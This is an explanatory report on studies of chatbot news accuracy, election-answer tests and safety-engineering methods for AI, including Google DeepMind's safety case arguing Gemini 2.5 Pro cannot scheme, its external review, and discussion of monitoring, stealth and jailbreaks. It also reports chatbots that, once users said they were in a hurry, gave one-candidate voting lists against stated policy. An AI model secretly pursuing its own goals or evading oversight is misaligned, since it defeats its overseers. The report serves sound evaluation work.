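In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity, telling them to use BBC sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks AI companies from its website but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then rated the answers, and the BBC published the results in February 2025.

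*Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and some issues in about nine out of ten. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers. According to the BBC's news story, 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

Some of the errors could have done harm. Gemini wrote that the NHS, Britain's health service, advises smokers who want to quit to choose methods other than vaping, but the NHS does recommend vaping to them. Eight of the 62 answers that quoted the BBC contained a quotation that was altered or didn't appear in the cited article.

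### The test in 14 languages

The BBC and EBU then ran a much larger study to find out whether the problems were peculiar to the BBC or to English. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four chatbots. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and were not chosen to be difficult. The study had 271 journalists rate 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to questions about local and national news. On each standard, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader.

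They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. The chatbots differed a good deal, though, and which one did worst depends on the standard. The last two columns here follow from the raw counts that the EBU published:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | Context |
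|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini ranked narrowly first on factual accuracy alone, but last by a wide margin on the journalists' overall figure. Excluding Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 45% overall.

Gemini's answers had two main sourcing faults. In 42% of them it gave no link to any specific page. In 54% it named a broadcaster as its source, in phrases such as "according to RTVE", while linking to another source or to nothing. The EBU suspects that its own instruction caused the second fault. Testers began each question with a request to use their broadcaster's sources where possible, and Gemini seems to have named the broadcaster without linking to it. Ordinary users rarely write such a request, so they probably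 see this fault less often, but the request does less to excuse the missing links.

The chatbots struggled most with stories that had changed quickly or needed careful attribution. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

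A journalist could need several hours to check one answer, so very few users would ever do it. The EBU concedes that a method that takes this much work can't easily become a regular benchmark, and it doesn't appear to have published another international round since. The readership-research institute Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa repeated the exercise in Poland and got similar results, according to Markowska (2026), who works there, in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*.

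### How much improved between the two rounds

Only the BBC took part in both studies, so only its answers can show a trend. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That drop is more than three times the standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. Confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

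The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free ones in the second, which may hide some progress. But the second set of questions had to be ready further in advance, so it included fewer breaking stories, which probably made the test easier.

The share of Gemini's answers with significant issues fell from 46% to 25%, the largest improvement in accuracy. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy didn't improve. This suggests new models did more for accuracy than the BBC's complaints, although the companies could have used those complaints when training the new models.

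### Turning complaints into tests

Engineers can't easily act on a complaint as general as "your chatbot distorts the news." The EBU's Toolkit breaks it into 38 numbered faults, each with a definition and usually one or two real examples. Fourteen concern sourcing. Fault 6.9, for instance, is citing a source that doesn't contain or support the claim. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about China's exports gave precise figures that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited.

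A developer could test for 6.9 automatically. A program would ask the chatbot a few thousand news questions, split each answer into separate claims and open the page cited for each claim. A second model would judge whether the page supports the claim, and journalists would check a sample of its judgments. The developer could rerun the test on every new version and compare the scores by language. The EBU wants companies to publish figures of that kind.

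An ordinary program can catch some faults, such as dead links (6.11) and quotations that differ from the original (2.1 and 2.2). Other faults will always be a matter of opinion. The EBU admits that whether a source has adequate editorial control is "inherently a question of judgement", and an AI company may not want to decide which publishers are reliable. Requirements can also conflict. The Toolkit treats a paywalled source as a fault because readers can't check it, but the best reporting on a story is sometimes behind a paywall, and publishers would like chatbots to use it.

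The EBU asks what level of performance would be "good enough" but sets no pass mark, so its Toolkit works better as a list of faults than as a standard a company could meet. No developer appears to have said that it uses the Toolkit. OpenAI did train ChatGPT on mental-health guides, but it wrote those itself, with clinicians it had engaged.

### What the four companies replied

OpenAI was the only one of the four companies whose reply appeared in the BBC's February 2025 story. It said that it helped users find good journalism through summaries, quotations and links, that it had worked with partners "to improve in-line citation accuracy", and that publishers could control how they appear in ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI described only work already under way, and didn't dispute any of the BBC's findings or promise any fixes.

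The companies had said even less by the time the news broke in October 2025. Reuters had asked them for comment, but its article *Top Chatbots Found to Misrepresent News* relied on older statements. Google had said on its website that it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the journalists who tested the chatbots had used the free default version.

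The companies heard the criticism, and at least one answered it in general terms. But none of the four appears to have named a change it made because of either study, so the improvement in the BBC's figures doesn't show that they acted on the criticism. The EBU joined the "Facts In: Facts Out" campaign, which asks AI companies to take more responsibility for how they handle news, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025).

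### Apple's news summaries

Apple did make a change, and publishers had asked for it. On newer iPhones, users could have Apple's AI condense their notifications, including alerts from news apps. The summaries appeared next to the publisher's logo, as if the publisher had written them. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* gives the sequence:

1. In December 2024 a summary of BBC alerts falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple that month.
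2. Apple didn't respond until January 2025, when it promised a software update that would make clearer that AI had written the summaries.
3. Critics said that this didn't go far enough. Reporters and readers had also found errors in summaries of the New York Times, Sky News and the Washington Post.
4. Later in January Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps, and put those for other apps in italics. It said it was working on improvements for a future update.

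The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders said the feature shouldn't return until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, which no developer could promise. The suspension prevented these errors while it lasted. Apple brought the summaries back for news apps later in 2025, with iOS 26, as an option that carries a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. This is closer to the labelling Apple offered in early January than to what the critics wanted. Apple apparently hasn't published an error rate for either version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the summaries became more accurate.

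Apple probably gave way because the complaint was simple. The BBC could point to a single false sentence under its own name, without needing a rating scale, and Apple could turn off the feature for one category of apps without retraining a model. Removing news from ChatGPT would be a much bigger loss for OpenAI, and most bad chatbot answers reach only one user, so journalists don't see them.

### Election questions in 2024 and 2026

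A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot can miss the chance to vote, so journalists and researchers have tested election questions repeatedly. In early 2024 more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics rated five models' answers to 26 questions voters might ask. They judged more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used a version for developers instead of the one the public uses, and Google made a similar objection. Anthropic accepted that its model's election information could be out of date. The broadcasters got no promise of a specific change, but Anthropic made one here, saying that it would soon start directing users with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan guide.

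There were several more tests before the US midterms of November 2026. Forum AI, a model-evaluation company run by Campbell Brown, formerly head of news partnerships at Meta, published one in May. It put more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times, reports that 35% of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. Forum AI ran a second test, on eight models, in the autumn.

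In October, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, had seven chatbots tested on real voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the results the day before the election. The British think tank Demos had tested five services before Scotland's election that year, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*.

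| Test | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% (Grok nearly 52%) |
| Forum AI, autumn | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 40% |
| Demos, Scotland | Answers with factual errors | 34.1% |
| IFPG, October | Answers with at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, October | Answers on how to vote that were outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

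The testers must have counted different things, since chatbots can't be wrong both 5% and 40% of the time on similar questions. IFPG counted only clear errors. Forum AI graded answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists, which may have been stricter. Longer answers also have more chances to go wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of such answers will contain an error. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency that publicised the second Forum AI test gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.

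Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3, election day, as the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. In IFPG's test, Claude was wrong or out of date on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers on elections and was still testing them, but did not say what it had changed. Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its testing through the developer interface, where some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. IFPG responded that it had compared the two routes internally and got similar results.

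Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a test through the developer interface will miss a safeguard such as an app notice that sends voters to an official guide. But Google and Meta made a similar objection in 2024, so by 2026 a company that relied on such safeguards could have had its own app tested on voting questions and published the score. The app's safeguards also don't cover products that other companies run on the developer interface. IFPG hasn't resolved the question, since its comparison was internal.

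Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published policies on how their chatbots should handle elections, so journalists could test the companies against their own rules. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. When the reporters added that they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave them a list of candidates to match their politics. The lists named one candidate per race, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy of giving "accurate and balanced" answers.

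In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots and search engines. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and did better than the search engines. Most tests of chatbots include no comparison with search engines, so it is hard to say whether a 14% error rate on voting rules is worse than what voters would find by themselves.

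### Publishers as judges

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, and publishers sell AI companies licences to their articles or, like the New York Times, sue them for unlicensed use. Both benefit from a finding that chatbots distort the news. Some participants in the EBU study were open about these interests. In its report, the EBU asks for more control over how AI companies use its members' work and for prominent links to it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a statement from Germany's international broadcaster DW, includes a call for creators to get a "fair share in the returns" from their content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which also took part, is suing OpenAI.

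The study had some protections against bias. The raters didn't know which chatbot had written an answer. They had definitions and examples of what counted as a significant issue, and weren't supposed to penalise a chatbot for ignoring their own broadcaster's articles. Each broadcaster's project team then checked every significant issue for evidence, and the central team checked the data again.

Hiding the chatbot's name stops a journalist from favouring one company over another, but every rater still knew that a machine had written the answer. The BBC and EBU didn't include answers by human journalists, so their results don't show how often raters would find significant issues in ordinary reporting. They also published no measure of agreement between raters. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU accepts that part of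 the gap may come from raters interpreting the scale differently. Some raters were exacting. When ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation", the Spanish evaluator called the difference "a very relevant nuance".

Journalists' standards and publishers' commercial interests overlap most on sourcing, because links bring visitors to the publishers' websites, so readers who distrust the publishers can discount that figure. The 20% figure for accuracy is harder to dismiss. Broadcasters don't earn money by correcting an error about who the pope is, and the report includes many of the wrong answers, so anyone can check them.

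Academics outside the news business have also tested chatbots on the news, and their results support the journalists' concern about sourcing. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from same-day stories in six regional BBC services and put them to six commercial models. The best models got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right, far better than the broadcasters' figures would suggest. But accuracy in Hindi averaged only 79%, and scores were 16 to 17 points lower in a parallel test with free answers, which are closer to what users actually get. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI article by two members of the team, attributes more than 70% of the errors to models either failing to find a relevant article or answering from a different one on the same topic. When a model found the right article, it nearly always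 gave the right answer.

Journalists have a reason to care about sources beyond professional standards and traffic, because a chatbot that retrieves the wrong article usually gets the facts wrong too. Publishers contribute to the problem when they block AI companies. In the Stanford test, GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably because their developers respect the BBC's block. The BBC lifted the block for both of its own studies and restored it afterwards, so the ChatGPT that people normally use has less BBC reporting to draw on than the version BBC journalists assessed.

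## What safety engineers count as a hazard, and how far developers use their methods

A safety engineer checks a chatbot's answer against its source, as a journalist does, but also asks who will act on the answer and who could stop them if it is wrong.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method safety engineers use to find hazards, defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss if the circumstances around it are bad enough. A chemical plant that leaks toxic gas is in a hazardous state even on a day when the wind carries the gas away from the town. The engineers can't control the wind, so they work on the leak. Flying isn't a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because a hazard has to be something the designers never want to happen.

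A hazard can arise even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't drive off them. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the ferries' movement triggered it. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground because the unfolding legs produced signals that looked like a landing. Engineers expected those signals, but the software's requirements didn't include them.

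A vulnerability can cause a hazard if an attacker exploits it. Leveson and Thomas cover security by having the analyst also ask whether an adversary could deliberately cause the hazard. Similarly, a bad model output is only a possible cause of a hazard. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose that a chatbot gives a nurse. But perhaps nobody would notice if the chatbot gave the right dose and the hospital's software filed it under the wrong patient, and the chatbot's answer would still count as correct on a test of its medical knowledge.

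Some safety engineers use "hazard" more broadly than Leveson and Thomas do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a model's knowledge of nerve agents is itself a hazard. Leveson and Thomas would look for a state, such as a stranger having working instructions for making one. AI developers mostly watch for dangerous abilities in the model, which fits the broader definition better.

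### Why testing the model isn't enough

Engineers traditionally studied a machine's safety by estimating how likely each part was to fail and combining the estimates. This works well for a steel tank, where moisture causes corrosion, corrosion weakens the metal and the metal gives way under pressure, so an engineer can prevent an explosion by preventing any one of these steps. Leveson and Thomas argue that the method works badly for systems full of software and people, which don't fail at random as valves do. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in use, because it depends on how the parts affect one another.

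A developer can therefore test a model for months without learning whether a product built on it is safe. The same model might write quiz questions for one company and sort emergency calls for another. The danger in sorting emergency calls depends on how quickly staff must act, whether they can see the original call, and what they do when the model is unavailable. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development. Firing birds at the propellers is one useful test among many, and nobody would approve an aircraft just because the test planes hadn't crashed.

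This advice is harder to follow for general-purpose AI. An aircraft manufacturer knows it is building an aircraft, but a language model ends up in thousands of products that other companies design. OpenAI can analyse ChatGPT as a whole system but not a hospital's own software that uses its models, so the hospital or its supplier would have to do part of the analysis.

### STPA on an invented news feature

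Leveson and Thomas teach a method called systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Engineers have used it widely in aviation, cars, rail and defence, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). To illustrate its four steps, suppose a phone's built-in AI condenses alerts from news apps into a line or two on the lock screen. This hypothetical feature resembles the news summaries that Apple suspended in 2025.

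The analysts start with losses, meaning outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. For the news feature, a reader might get hurt, a false story might ruin somebody's reputation, or readers might stop trusting a publisher. The phone company might not think of the last one unless it asked publishers. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to these losses:

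- False attribution: the lock screen shows a claim under the name of a publisher that didn't make it.
- Stale claim: the lock screen shows a claim that its publisher has corrected.
- Missing warning: the lock screen leaves out an urgent warning that a publisher has sent.

Leveson and Thomas would treat "the model hallucinates" as a cause, like brake failure, so it doesn't belong on this list. Analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook others. Each hazard can be restated as a rule for the designers. For example, the lock screen must not show a claim that its publisher has corrected.

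In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. For the news feature it contains roughly this:

| Controller | What it can do | What information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Send an alert or a correction | How many readers open the story |
| Summarising software | Display, replace or remove a summary | The text of each alert |
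| Reader | Open the story, turn summaries off | The summary, and the full story if they open it |
| Product team | Change the software's rules, switch summaries off for all news apps | Usage figures and complaints |

Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram can make flaws obvious, as it does here. The publisher is the first to know that a claim is wrong but can't see the summary or take it down, while the product team that can take it down will probably be the last to hear about the mistake.

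The third step is to ask how each order in the diagram could produce a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call an order that could do so an unsafe control action, and they say the four kinds below cover every possibility. The examples concern the software's order to display a summary.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the order | The software displays nothing about a flood warning that arrives among a dozen sports alerts | Missing warning |
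| Giving the order | It merges two publishers' alerts and displays the result under one publisher's logo | False attribution |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It holds a flood warning for an hour to group it with later alerts | Missing warning |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It keeps a summary on the screen after the publisher has corrected the alert | Stale claim |

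Each entry has to include the circumstances, because displaying a summary is normally harmless.

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and they can involve anything from a flat battery to a company's management. For example, a summary might stay up after a correction because the news app sent the correction as an ordinary new alert, with no link to the old one, so the software can't detect that the summary is out of date. The designers may have limited the software to one rewrite an hour to save power. Or the software may issue the removal command correctly, but the lock screen may fail to refresh. The product team could also be at fault. If a publisher complains on a Saturday, the message may sit in a general feedback queue while nobody on duty has the authority to switch the summaries off.

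The scenarios suggest different repairs, none of which requires a better model. News apps could mark corrections, so that the software removes the old summary at once. Ordinary code could show emergency alerts word for word. Publishers could have a phone number for someone who can turn the feature off.

### What an accuracy test would miss

Suppose the company tests the feature on 1,000 real alerts, and journalists compare each summary with its alert and find them all accurate. The company could be fairly confident that the model rarely makes things up. But all four unsafe actions in the table could still happen, because they depend on timing, grouping, logos and corrections, and the journalists checked each summary only against its own alert.

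STPA doesn't produce an error rate, so the company would still need the accuracy test to find out whether the model invents a claim once in ten summaries or once in ten thousand.

An invented example can't show that STPA finds problems a sensible product manager would miss, because whoever invents it already knows where the faults are. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But STPA is their own method, and their handbook mostly refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons.

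A trial at Google, which applied STPA to the reliability of its online services, is better evidence. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and an outage is easier to recognise than the harm from a misleading answer. But the trial suggests that the method needn't be expensive.

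### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI has applied safety engineering to a language model at least once. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's analysis of Codex, an early model for writing code. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, though Heidy Khlaaf, one of the two lead authors, had left before it was published.

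Engineers normally know roughly how a machine can fail before they begin a hazard analysis. Nobody knew this about large language models, so the team first tested what Codex could do and found that it could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. The team then looked for hazards outside the model's output as well, including misleading documentation, legal liability and users trusting the tool too much, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel".

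The team gave each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), which together determine what the company must do. One sample hazard was that Codex, given code with a bug, would continue with more bugs. The team rated this 2B, which is unacceptable under the paper's table and grounds for stopping operations immediately. With controls such as security scanners and targeted training, the team expected the rating to improve to 2C, a risk that senior managers must accept or reject. Code that builds in bias against some groups had the same two ratings.

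This system has an advantage over an ordinary test score because the rating determines who has to make a decision. But the published table is a simplified sample, and the improved ratings are the team's estimates. The paper doesn't report what OpenAI's managers decided or whether anyone measured the faults again afterwards.

The ratings also go out of date. The team considered it improbable that Codex would help someone build a weapons system, because the model could only handle small, tightly specified problems. Today's coding agents don't have that limit, so OpenAI would have to rate the hazard again. The paper recommends continuous testing for this reason. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a similar analysis of a later model, and Mylius found that the company's 2024 safety framework had no structured method for identifying hazards.

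### What the safety frameworks describe

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do about them. Mylius examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting as ways of identifying dangers, but none describes a systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, a company can't be very confident that it hasn't missed something important.

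This finding covers documents published by early 2025, and companies may do more than they publish. Google, for example, had already tried STPA elsewhere in its business. Mylius therefore asks developers to name their hazard analysis method, which would take almost no effort, and to try STPA on a single danger. One or two people would do the analysis, compare the hazards they found with those the company already knew about, and record how long it took. No developer appears to have published such a trial.

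Developers could object that STPA is slow, that they lack people trained in it, and that its results depend on the analysts' opinions. Mylius replies that someone who already works in system safety could learn it in a few weeks, and that opinion is hard to avoid when a danger has no history to measure. The second reply is only partly convincing because, even if the list of four kinds of unsafe action is complete, the analysts still choose the losses and draw the diagram, and the analysis won't cover any person or company they forget to include.

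Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is more detailed than the version Mylius read. It follows a sequence a safety engineer would recognise: identify risks, assess them without safeguards, add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. Its tests are supposed to account for the tools people will probably attach to a model. It also adds a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are serious but less extreme.

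The first step in that sequence has changed least. Google identifies risks using its own lists of risk types, its staff's expertise and outside research, and the framework doesn't name a method for finding hazards. The framework also still begins with the model. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable for the framework's purposes and leaves other dangers to its general responsibility practices, so the invented news feature would pass easily.

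### Safety cases, and who writes them

Safety engineers in many industries use the results of a hazard analysis to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and tall buildings. A company writing one has to argue convincingly that its own system is safe enough, instead of only meeting a fixed list of requirements. But a safety case can merely rubber-stamp a decision, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

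Google DeepMind has written about AI safety cases in some detail, and its staff acknowledge that much is missing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that developers can argue inability for current models, meaning that the models couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried, but warn that this argument may stop working soon. A developer would then need to show that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, that training had given the model the intended goals, or that researchers understood its inner workings well enough to certify it. They describe the last of these as a long way off. They say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but that researchers can't yet translate this into a level of risk.

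In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) committed to developing a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of ability in an area open to misuse. Under its 2026 framework, a safety case informs the decision about any model that reaches a critical level, but isn't required at the new tracked levels. Anthropic's policy also includes safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research programme in 2024.

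Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, call the debate about safety cases for AI "nascent" and think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the practice. Their main complaint is that the work starts too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and continue it until the system goes out of use, so it can change what they build. AI researchers mostly propose writing one when the model is finished, to argue that it can be released. By then it is usually too late to filter the training data.

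Feakins and colleagues also found simpler mistakes. One published template uses test results to support a claim that a system poses no new cyberattack risk, but doesn't explain why the results justify the claim. Some AI researchers doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is for gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This addresses his point about evidence, but it gives a company in a hurry no new reason to do the work.

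The published examples of safety cases also tend to cover isolated problems, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). The paper offers reusable templates and illustrates them with a government system that evaluates bids for contracts.

### Six reviewers and a safety case for Gemini

Google DeepMind published one of the most complete examples in 2025, a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that addressed the risk of the model scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

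*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers, including specialists in safety assurance and in AI, spent about four person-months checking the safety case's argument. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, but they couldn't tell what system it covered. "Gemini" might mean only the language model, or the model with its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind hadn't published a hazard analysis with the case, so the reviewers made their own.

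They also used accidents to dispute the claim about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, only access to a system where one change could do enormous damage.

The CrowdStrike example is strong because it shows that ordinary checks can let a disastrous change through. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Google DeepMind's standard seems to be higher still. Shah and colleagues describe severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale and leave society to decide exactly where it begins. A reader who accepts that standard might reject both examples. This supports the reviewers' complaint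 that the safety case never defined severe harm, since nobody can test the claim without knowing what would count against it.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They argued that no set of product tests could justify releasing a highly dangerous system without evidence about how the company develops and oversees it. Aviation and the nuclear industry require such evidence.

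Some of the other criticisms depend on the reviewers' preferred method. The reviewers marked the case down for departing from a format called Claims Arguments Evidence, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop the framework they used. They also judged the case as if it had supported a decision to release the model, though they couldn't establish whether it had done so or was only a research exercise. They acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

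Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review doesn't report any resulting change. The April 2026 framework includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but Google published it ten days before the review's date and had already been working on both abilities.

### Whether the methods transfer

Some people in AI safety think that other fields' safety practices can't work for the most advanced systems, however carefully developers apply them. Joshua Achiam, one of the OpenAI staff who wrote the Codex analysis, disagreed in a 2021 post on Twitter. He called the rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that researchers should write a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how a system should behave in each area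 of use and how much error to tolerate.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and one of the people Achiam was addressing, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He had been a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a spacecraft that entered the sun's outer atmosphere. He says he isn't an expert, but he had seen how they worked. They knew exactly what each device had to do and under what conditions. They understood it well enough to predict its behaviour from its parts, and they tested those predictions in detail.

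Byrnes objects that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a capable human can. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI like this would be valuable because it would do things its makers hadn't thought of, so they couldn't list the right behaviour in advance.

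Achiam and Byrnes agree on more than this suggests. Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the "bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time, as he thinks AGI would. If developers can't apply them to AGI, he sees that as a reason to criticize OpenAI and the other companies racing to build it.

One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Leveson's methods don't need a full specification, because the analyst only has to describe the outcomes to prevent and the states that lead to them. The news feature supports this point, since its rule about corrected claims doesn't require anyone to define a good summary. Byrnes had anticipated a version of this reply. He argues that a clever AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it followed only the letter. If it followed the spirit, the instruction "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows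 how to make an AI reliably obey either.

STPA's usefulness probably depends on where the developer can enforce a rule. Ordinary code can remove a stale summary or stop an email assistant from sending mail, whatever the model does. STPA is useful for finding such rules, and Byrnes's argument barely applies to them. His objection is strong for a rule such as "the agent must not mislead its supervisor", which has to work inside the model. STPA can show that this rule matters and suggest a separate check on the agent, but it can't make the agent honest.

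Another reader noted that AI companies already write long and growing specifications for how their chatbots should behave, and that people who judge by current trends will expect this to continue working. Byrnes distinguishes between reliability in familiar conditions and robustness in new ones. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a dry indoor track and fail in cold rain. He cites jailbreaks as evidence that language models are much more reliable than robust. A third reader suggested that a data centre could run many AIs that check each other, since engineers know how to build dependable systems from undependable parts. But Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems are more likely than human employees to make the same mistake at the same time.

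Google DeepMind's position falls somewhere between the two. Shah and colleagues divide the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment (when the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from many people and systems acting together. They believe standard safety engineering can greatly reduce mistakes, and that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They therefore leave mistakes out of their plan, apart from a few brief recommendations. They also leave out structural risks, because each needs its own solution.

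These are the two kinds of risk that safety engineers know most about. Barrett and colleagues dispute the reasoning about mistakes, arguing that ordinary unreliability in a model with access to Google's systems could cause severe harm without any scheming. Shah and colleagues could be right that the usual methods would deal with it, but only if someone at Google uses them, and the company's framework doesn't commit it to a hazard analysis.

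## Evaluators under contract and the limits of their independence

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't establish what system it covered or whether the company had used it to decide on a release. An outside evaluator under contract can often settle questions like these, because the developer shows it unreleased models and internal documents. In return the evaluator accepts the developer's conditions, which limit how independent its findings can be. Four questions help to sort those conditions out:

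1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who sets the scope, meaning the questions the evaluator may investigate?
3. Who controls access to models, records and staff?
4. Who can stop the evaluator from publishing?

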